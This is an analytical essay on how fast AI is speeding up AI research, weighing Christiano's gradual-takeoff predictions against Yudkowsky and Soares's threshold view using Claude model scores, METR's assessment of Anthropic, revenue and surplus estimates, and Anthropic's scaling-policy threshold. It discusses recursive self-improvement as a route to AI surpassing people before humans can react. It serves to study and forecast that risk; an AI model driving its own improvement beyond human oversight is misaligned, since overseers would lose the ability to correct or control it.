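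Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved told it in interviews that the AI models available at the time had given them no significant help, but it kept the details secret. A larger training run could also have contributed, since a research advance can make a larger model worthwhile. The public evidence isn't enough to show how much each contributed, but it counts against AI self-improvement as the main cause.

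#### Did later models keep up the pace?

If Mythos Preview had crossed a threshold, later models should have moved further and further above the old line. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos announcement, was only about one point above the line, and Opus 4.8 was also close to it. These models had smaller gains than Mythos Preview and did not set new records, so they are a limited test. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, is a better test.

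| Date of calculation | Model | Score on Anthropic's index | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 158.9 | 156.2–162.8 |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 159.5 | 156.3–165.5 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 160.7 | 157.4–167.1 |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 |

Anthropic recalculates all the scores whenever it adds new results, so only scores with the same date are directly comparable. Mythos 5 gained 2.4 points in about two months, or 14 points a year, almost exactly the old pace. Anthropic concluded in June that its models were following the old trend line, shifted upwards. It described the Mythos Preview jump as "a one-time event" in September, when Mythos 5.1 gained a similar amount over a slightly longer period.

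But the ranges are several times wider than the gains, so they leave plenty of room for a faster trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic's progress since October 2025 to be roughly twice as fast as before. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph and argued that METR had ruled out a jump on its own, but not a jump followed by faster progress. A jump followed by progress about 1.63 times as fast as before fitted the data quite well.

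A speedup in AI progress need not come from AI doing the research. The best scores on the public index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That was roughly when companies started training models to reason at length before answering. The blogger nostalgebraist writes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't until late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit later.

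Mythos Preview was therefore a jump for Anthropic, worth about half a year of its earlier progress, and later models did not keep pulling away nearly as fast. This is much closer to what Christiano expected than to the gap between people and chimpanzees, though one release can't rule out larger jumps.

### Danger without a threshold

Yudkowsky and Soares still think that AI will probably cross critical thresholds. But they say in the same online material that their case for danger requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people, whether quickly or slowly. They consider a very fast takeoff through self-improvement "decently likely", and it matters in practice mainly because people may have little time to act once the danger is obvious.

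Smooth progress over the next few years would therefore not refute their conclusion, though it would count against Soares's reason for doubting the forecast.

### Which jumps would break the forecast?

A one-time jump in ability would mostly make takeoff start earlier. If the trend implied that AI would take over most AI research in 24 months, a jump worth five months of progress would bring that forward to 19 months. Progress would then continue at the same rate as before, so the estimated speed of takeoff would hardly change.

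A lasting increase in the rate matters more. If progress became 90% faster, as it did on the public index in 2024, the same 24 months of progress would take less than 13 months. Takeoff would also start from a faster pace. Forecasters would have to measure the new rate, but the method would still work if they had time to do that before AI took over the research.

The method fails if a jump skips the period when AI and people contribute similar amounts to research. Suppose AI does a tenth as much research as people when a new idea suddenly lets the same chips run more AI, and so do more research. The table assumes that AI and human effort add up, that doubling the total doubles the rate of progress, and that software efficiency normally improves 3.2-fold a year, as in Tadepalli's estimate for running AI.

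| Sudden gain in efficiency | Equivalent progress at the usual rate | AI effort compared with human effort | Time for an advance that takes people alone a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.1 times | 11 months |
| 2-fold | 7 months | 0.2 times | 10 months |
| 10-fold | 2 years | Equal | 6 months |
| 100-fold | 4 years | 10 times | 5 weeks |

A twofold gain, the lower of Christiano's two figures for a single innovation, barely affects the pace. A tenfold gain removes most of the warning, but research still moves slowly enough for people to follow. A hundredfold gain skips the period of rough equality. Limits on compute and duplicated effort would reduce all of these effects.

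The forecast becomes more vulnerable to a sudden jump as AI does a larger share of the research. If AI already did as much research as people, a tenfold gain in AI's output would raise the total from twice what people could do alone to eleven times. A jump like Mythos Preview, which apparently came with a much larger model, has less effect than its test scores suggest, because each copy needs more computing power and a company can run fewer of them.

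An essential research skill that AI gained only in the last stage could cause a similar break without any gain in efficiency. AI might do nearly everything except choose which experiments are worth running, and people would limit the pace until a new model could make those choices too. If earlier models had shown no partial ability, forecasters would have no trend to extrapolate. Measuring how much AI speeds up whole research projects would then give better warning than scoring it on separate tasks, but it would still miss a skill that appeared all at once.

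Outsiders could also see a jump where a company's own researchers saw steady progress. Christiano noted in 2021 that a large private project can do years of work before announcing anything. Even without secrecy, companies release new models only every few months. If progress became fast enough, two successive releases could differ enormously even if each internal version between them was only slightly better than the last.

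## How have the predictions of 2022 fared?

Christiano's 2022 comment listed predictions that follow from the boring picture. He wanted Yudkowsky and Soares to make their own predictions about the next five years, so that people could later check whose were closer. That period runs until mid-2027, but there is already enough evidence to judge most of Christiano's predictions.

| Prediction | What would have counted against it |
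|---|---|
| AI automates AI research by programming and running experiments, much as people do | AI improving AI by methods that researchers don't recognise |
| AI becomes superhuman at many other tasks before it becomes superhuman at AI research | AI far ahead of people at AI research but ordinary at most other things |
| When AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems produce at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other fields, with a median guess of $1 trillion | A doubling while AI was worth little to the rest of the economy |
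| The strongest systems come from large laboratories, and single innovations have modest effects | A small team taking the lead, or one idea that cuts the compute needed for an impressive result a hundredfold |
| Most progress comes from scale, better data and training objectives, gradual changes in design, and teams of models | Most progress coming from something else, such as a program that understands and rewrites its own code |

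Christiano also expected AI's usefulness to follow fairly smooth trends, which it mostly has, apart from jumps like Claude Mythos Preview.

### Programming and experiments

The most detailed evidence on the first prediction is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, Anthropic wanted lawmakers to start thinking about recursive self-improvement. It therefore had a message to promote, but it was fairly open about the weaknesses of its figures.

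In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would have done otherwise, so the time a person would have needed for it doesn't count as time saved. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them.

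Evidence from outside Anthropic suggests how large the overstatement could be. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Three generations of AI tools together raised the number of code changes by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. If releases at Anthropic also grew a sixth as much as code, eight times the code would mean only about twice as many releases. This is only a rough guide, because Anthropic's engineers have better tools than most. They have also run into a limit, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

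In March, Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had judged an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed questions, and partly because people are bad at estimating such gains. Even an accurate answer would measure only how much faster people do their own work, and AI progress as a whole speeds up much less than that.

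These figures concern how much AI contributes, but Christiano's prediction was mainly about how it would do the work. He expected AI to do research in a relatively "dumb" way, trying many things and taking small steps. A test that Anthropic runs on every new model fits this description well. Claude has to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

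The figure of 52 depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. It is more useful for comparing models with each other and with people. On this narrow task, AI went from slightly below a good human result to far above it in less than a year.

In a more open-ended experiment, a group of Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran tests and shared their findings. The researchers measured the gap between how well the strong model did with the weak supervisor and how well it did when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over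 cleanly to full-size models.

Christiano was less clearly right that AI researchers would rely heavily on human oversight and imitation. The models learn first from human text and code, but AI companies have increasingly trained them by trial and error as well. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed code change. But the first prediction was right on the main point, since people can still follow what Claude does. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code is now about as good as human code, including in being clear enough for another engineer to build on.

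### Mathematics before research judgement

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which Claude had found, was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Earlier that month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the company's newest model had solved two open problems in black hole physics and had taken 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

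Claude is much less impressive at running a research programme. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, which solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to aim for and which information mattered most. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 that month and found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable results, but still thought the model was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

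AI has become superhuman at some very hard intellectual work before becoming superhuman at AI research, as Christiano expected. His range of 15% to 60% of tasks is impossible to score, because he didn't list the tasks or say how to weight them. It is also too early to count, because AI hasn't yet overtaken people at AI research as a whole.

The comparison between mathematics and AI research is also complicated, because Claude already beats skilled people at some parts of AI research, such as speeding up training code. As in mathematics, a computer can check the results of these parts. Even with the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. So AI may become superhuman first at the checkable parts of every field, including AI research, and stay weaker for longer at deciding what is worth doing.

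Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement. It collected 129 moments from real sessions where a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed other Claude models only the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

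Anthropic had picked those moments because the person's choice could have been better. When it repeated the test on 127 moments where the person had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. That suggests AI can often improve on a researcher's bad decisions but rarely on the good ones. The results may also be somewhat biased because the judge was another copy of Claude.

### Hundreds of billions of dollars

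The third prediction applies once AI has doubled the pace of AI research. This has probably happened at Anthropic, where METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found progress to be about twice as fast as a year earlier. In September, Anthropic's own measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI. By early November, the company was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for such a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already met it. Late 2026 is therefore a reasonable time to test the prediction, though Anthropic may be ahead of the rest of the field.

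Revenue is the easiest thing to check. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year before (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). That is a rate of $68 billion a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). Together that is about $118 billion a year, roughly an eighth of Christiano's $1 trillion. Google, Microsoft and others also sell AI, so the industry total is higher.

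But Christiano was predicting the value that AI produces, which isn't the same as revenue. If a customer pays $1,000 for AI that does $5,000 worth of work, the revenue is $1,000 and the customer keeps the other $4,000 of value, which economists call surplus. Revenue can also be higher than the value produced, because a customer may pay for AI and get nothing useful from it.

The surplus can be especially large when a product is free or competition keeps its price low. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) studied card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that only about 2.9% were paying for a major AI service in April 2026, nearly all of them $30 a month or less. Customers also switched easily between services. Egan and colleagues conclude that companies will have trouble raising prices, so users should keep a large share of the value.

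Economists have tried to measure this surplus by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up all AI tools for a month. In an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson put the surplus for Americans in 2024 at $97 billion. Four of the largest AI providers earned only about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States that year. The tracker on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the surplus at $116 billion a year in July 2025 and $183 billion a year in July 2026.

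These totals depend on a small number of people who say they value AI very highly. The paper behind the tracker, *What is Generative AI Worth?*, found in March 2026 that users would want an average of $124.50 to go without AI for a month, but the median was $11.40. With 115 million users, the average implies a surplus of $172 billion a year. If every user valued AI at the median, the total would be about $16 billion.

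A third approach is to count what goes into AI. Korinek and McKelvey estimate in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* that the American AI economy was worth about $250 billion in 2025. This figure is roughly what buyers spend on AI computing power (Conversable Economist, 2026).

| Measure | Amount per year | Why it differs from the value AI produces |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, late 2026 | $118 billion | Omits other AI companies and customers' surplus |
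| Surplus of American consumers, July 2026 | $183 billion | Omits the price users pay, most gains to employers, and other countries |
| American spending on AI computing power, 2025 | $250 billion | Measures a cost, part of which goes into training future models |

The first two rows measure different parts of the value, so adding them makes sense and gives about $300 billion. This is enough for "hundreds of billions", though more than half comes from a survey. If nothing else counted, reaching $1 trillion would require customers to get about $8.50 of value for every dollar they pay Anthropic and OpenAI. That ratio is possible, but there is little sign of it in business.

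If AI were already making businesses vastly more productive, economic statistics should start to show it. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so an extra $1 trillion would be about 3%. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that AI's effect on productivity growth appeared small so far and that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, sees some signs of higher productivity but calls them "debatable and not large". These statistics are evidence against a very large gain to American business, but they don't contradict the consumer surveys because they miss most of the benefit to people who use AI for free.

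The prediction's lower bound was therefore probably right, and its median was probably too high. If AI was worth about $300 billion a year when it doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, it was worth about a third of what Christiano expected. That would be closer than he predicted to the threshold picture, in which the world still looks fairly normal when AI research takes off.

The miss is fairly small in terms of time. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion a year between January and August 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). If value grows about as fast as revenue did in those years, AI will close a threefold gap in a year or less. But growth has since slowed. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second, and OpenAI's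 revenue was flat in October and November.

### Large laboratories and modest innovations

Christiano expected the most powerful AI systems to come from large laboratories with compute budgets of at least hundreds of millions of dollars. If anything, this prediction was too cautious. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Its main rivals, OpenAI and Google, are also very large, and no small team has overtaken them.

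Christiano also expected much of the profit to go to companies that train large models or build large computing clusters. Companies that train models have plenty of revenue but not much profit yet. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because it had to buy expensive compute at short notice. It also lost about $600 million of revenue to price cuts and discounts. A lot of the money is therefore going to suppliers of compute, which his prediction also covered.

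It is harder to judge whether single innovations have had modest effects. Reasoning models, which companies train to think at length before answering, are the hardest case for Christiano. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The data best fitted a sudden jump when reasoning models arrived, after which they improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves also fitted well, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

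Christiano's limit of a tenfold cut in compute is easy to apply to a one-time gain but not to a lasting change in the rate of improvement. Suppose the old approach gains the equivalent of a tenfold increase in compute each year. An approach that improves twice as fast gains the equivalent of a hundredfold increase each year, so it is ahead by a factor of 10 after one year and 100 after two.

If all of that counts as one innovation, reasoning models could contradict the prediction. But the later gains also came from further research and a greater focus on reinforcement learning across the industry. The initial jump is a fairer comparison, but Epoch AI measured it in test performance, which doesn't translate directly into compute. Reasoning spread from OpenAI to its competitors, as Christiano expected of research advances, and didn't give one company a permanent lead. He was right about the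 large laboratories, but reasoning models leave it unclear whether he was right about the size of innovations.

### Where the progress came from

Christiano was least confident in the last prediction, giving a 50% chance that a reasonable person would agree in hindsight that a significant majority of progress had come from four sources: larger models; data and training objectives that better capture the desired abilities; steady improvements in model design and optimisation; and cleverer ways of combining many models into teams.

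Korinek and McKelvey calculate that American AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. Better algorithms contributed more to this growth than either new data centres or more efficient chips. This is compatible with the prediction, because three of Christiano's four sources of progress are improvements in software.

Anthropic says its researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is close to what Christiano had in mind. It names only two recent ideas that changed the field, and both are older than his comment. They are the transformer and the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only some of its parts for each input. Teams of models have also become important, and Claude agents now hand hours of work to other agents.

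Reasoning models are again hard to classify. Training a model on problems with checkable answers arguably counts as a better training objective, which is one of the four sources. Letting it think for longer before it answers uses more compute without making the model larger, and doesn't clearly belong to any of them. Someone who treats reasoning as a separate source, and credits it with most of the progress since 2024, could say that the prediction failed. Most people would probably say it was right, but its categories are so broad that this isn't very impressive.

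### Would the threshold picture have predicted the same?

Soares didn't offer competing predictions. He said that he had no sharp expectations about what the field would achieve in the near term, and that he could more easily guess the result of a particular experiment if somebody described the setup. Christiano had already written in his comment that if Yudkowsky and Soares didn't disagree with his predictions, they shouldn't cite anything from the next five years as evidence for their view over his. By the same reasoning, Christiano can't take much credit for predictions that they might also have made.

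A successful prediction supports a view only to the extent that the result was more likely under that view than under its rival. Suppose, for illustration, that the events of 2022 to 2026 had an 80% chance of happening if the boring picture is right and a 60% chance if the threshold picture is right. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now give the boring picture a 57% chance. Most of the results on Christiano's list also seem to be only somewhat more likely under the boring picture.

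Anthropic in 2026 fits the early stage of the threshold picture fairly well. Claude is superhuman at speeding up training code, while people choose the goals and struggle to review everything it writes. The threshold picture is also consistent with large laboratories, since Yudkowsky set his 2021 scenario inside an AI company. It is consistent with the success in mathematics too, since the argument that scientific ability comes in steps also implies success in many fields at about the same time.

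Two results favour Christiano more clearly. First, AI learned to program from human code and works in ways that people recognise, which counts against Yudkowsky's older idea of a machine with a special sense for code. Soares had mostly dropped that idea by 2022, so the result counts less against his later view. Second, AI now contributes a great deal to AI research while people still matter. In Christiano's version of the threshold picture, people do most of the research until shortly before takeoff. That would still fit 2026 if takeoff were only months away, although the mathematics of *k* is also consistent with AI speeding up research several-fold before the threshold.

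AI's economic value is slight evidence in the other direction. Christiano expected AI to have changed the world more than it has by the time AI research sped up.

None of the five predictions covers what happens when AI takes over the choice of research goals, which is where the two pictures differ most. Gradual improvement in AI's judgement, with research speeding up alongside it, would be much stronger evidence for the boring picture than the success of any prediction on the 2022 list. But if research suddenly accelerates once people no longer choose the goals, Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly say that the earlier successes had little to do with the disagreement.

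## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

Christiano's way of forecasting takeoff requires measuring the human-driven rate and the *speed-up*, which is the current pace of AI progress divided by that rate. A speed-up of 2 means that AI improves in six months as much as it would have in a year with people doing nearly all the research.

Researchers can estimate the speed-up from the top down, by comparing the present trend in AI capabilities with an earlier one and judging how much of the difference AI has caused. They can also work from the bottom up, by finding out how much faster individual researchers work with AI and calculating how much that speeds up overall progress. The most thorough attempt so far, METR's assessment of Anthropic, mainly used the first method.

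### Measuring the pace of progress

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes in 50% of attempts. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to task length. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is much shorter.

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so their pace can be expressed as a doubling time. METR first estimated this at seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's first update of 2026, puts growth at that point at about tenfold a year, or a doubling time of about three and a half months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year.

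Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four makes progress 1.75 times as fast, but much of that change came while AI was still contributing little to research. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' spending on compute. A company that uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that share quickly for a while, but not past 100%. So it's unclear which doubling time to use as the human-driven rate, and using seven months gives a much larger estimate of today's speed-up than using four.

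The other common measure is a capability index such as Epoch AI's, which assumes that each model has a single level of capability, *C*, and that each test has a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, *a*. The model's expected score on the test is then

1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

On a test with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 27%, one at 150 should score 50% and one at 170 should score 88%. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities and difficulties together to best match the published results. It can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. The index can also keep rising after models have reached nearly 100% on the older tests.

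The weakness of an index is that its points have no natural size. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't affect whether progress has doubled in speed. But if researchers assume that the hardest tests are further apart in difficulty, the newest models will also look further apart, and recent progress will look faster.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

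Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, but it did get their test scores and the date each model became available to most employees. This information matters because a company may use a model internally for months before the public hears of it. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. A lasting increase in the pace looks more likely when the newer internal models are included.

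METR's main calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. This would mean Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year.

| Calculation | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5–2.8 times |
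| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Rates that METR said would not surprise it | Around 1.3 or 3 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or scale. The choice of scale makes a large difference. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 times, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

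The estimate of 1.4 with all developers' models included is also much lower than 1.9. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestions that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less finely tuned to the tests than other companies' models are. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make its later progress look like a bigger change than it was.

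Most of the METR team nevertheless settled on about 2, partly because of evidence they couldn't publish. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz reports that the removed material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't check why METR saw nothing that would clearly stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

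Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about how to put it together.

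### How much of the increase comes from AI?

Models can start improving faster even if AI isn't helping with the research. The simplest explanation for an acceleration at Anthropic would be that the company had begun to increase its training compute more quickly. If a company goes from doubling its training compute every year to doubling it every six months, its models will improve faster even if its researchers have no better ideas than before. Steady growth in compute can't explain an acceleration, because it was already part of the earlier trend. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked at Anthropic's internal figures for training compute and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause.

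METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It stressed that this figure was subjective and very uncertain, and it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that implementing an idea used to take a day or two, which ruled out some experiments, and that people now test many more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

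The switch to reasoning models may have contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, speeding up Anthropic's progress about a year after OpenAI's. nostalgebraist points out that nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, since the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. If people would have reached the faster pace without AI, it is the new human-driven rate, and AI's contribution is small. METR's answer seems to be that other causes started the acceleration and AI is now keeping it going. This is possible, because the easy gains from a new training method run out, but Cotra says Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing it.

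Computing power for experiments raises a separate problem. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute that goes into training, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Some of the acceleration would then come from those chips. Under a model that he borrows from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation,

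speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If labour and research compute both quadruple, software progress becomes four times as fast, but if only labour quadruples, it becomes only 2.1 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below 50% once the extra compute is counted separately.

This is partly a disagreement about what to count as AI's contribution, since Anthropic may have bought the extra chips only because AI had made them more useful. But the distinction matters for a forecast, because AI labour can grow as fast as software improves, while someone has to buy or build each additional chip.

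The speed-up from AI also depends on how much of the increase in pace AI caused. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be running at 1.2 times the old rate. The speed-up from AI is then 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The table applies the same calculation to other values.

| Current pace compared with the earlier period | Speed-up if AI causes 80% of the increase | Speed-up if AI causes 50% |
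|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 times | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The true figure could be slightly higher if AI was already helping during the earlier period. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, eight months before that period ended, so the baseline isn't purely human. A speed-up of about 1.3 to 1.7 times fits the public evidence better than a doubling. The evidence that METR couldn't publish may support a higher figure.

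### Progress on well-specified tasks

METR's conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. These tasks are easier to test, and reinforcement learning works best on them because a computer can check the model's answers and reward correct ones. AI companies could therefore make the index rise faster without making their models much better at work that nobody can score automatically, such as choosing what to research next.

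METR tried to measure this in its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its set. For one task, models had to design new tests of AI that METR's staff could use. According to Newsroom America, the staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

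Company data suggest that AI could perform much worse on ordinary research work than on tests. In November OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers its use of AI agents, how its researchers spend their time, and how many experiments they run. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared these data and similar figures from Google with METR's time horizons. He estimated that the best models in September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. The companies' figures for real work imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Part of the gap comes from comparing different models, but even for matching models the horizon on METR's scale was 33 to 41 times as long.

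A fixed gap like this wouldn't affect the speed-up, because if real-world horizons were always a fortieth of the tested ones, both would double at the same rate. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, tests are overstating how fast AI is improving as well as how capable it is.

His comparison has weaknesses. The horizons on METR's scale are estimates from capability index scores, and four months is a short time to measure a trend. He also has little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. Still, the comparison is a good reason to treat a doubling on the index as an upper estimate of how much faster AI is getting better at research as a whole.

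### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for meeting this threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and it must be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

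The first condition is strict because its baseline is the *fastest* earlier rate. If Anthropic had a period of unusually quick progress before AI was much help, the current pace would have to be twice that. The second condition is much looser because it requires only that AI is a plausible cause. METR's estimate that AI causes 80% of the acceleration more than satisfies it, and Tadepalli's lower share arguably does too.

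In August Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version of the report was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

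METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a May review, METR had also criticised Anthropic's previous report, from February, for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

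No available method could distinguish 1.97 from 2, since METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. A company that waits for clear proof of a doubling will probably cross the threshold well before it says so, but one that acts whenever a doubling is plausible will sometimes act too early. Anthropic's policy mentions expected as well as observed progress, which points towards acting early, but in August the company still concluded from an estimate just below the threshold that it hadn't crossed it.

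### How much faster do individual people work?

The bottom-up method starts with *labour uplift*, which is how many times faster people get their own work done with AI. The most reliable way to measure this is a randomised trial. In 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether AI could be used on each task, and the developers took 19% longer on the tasks where it was allowed.

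The developers had expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%, so they were wrong about whether AI had helped them at all. The trial covered people who knew their projects extremely well and used the tools of early 2025, so it is weak evidence about researchers at an AI company today. It is much stronger evidence that people can't judge how much AI speeds them up.

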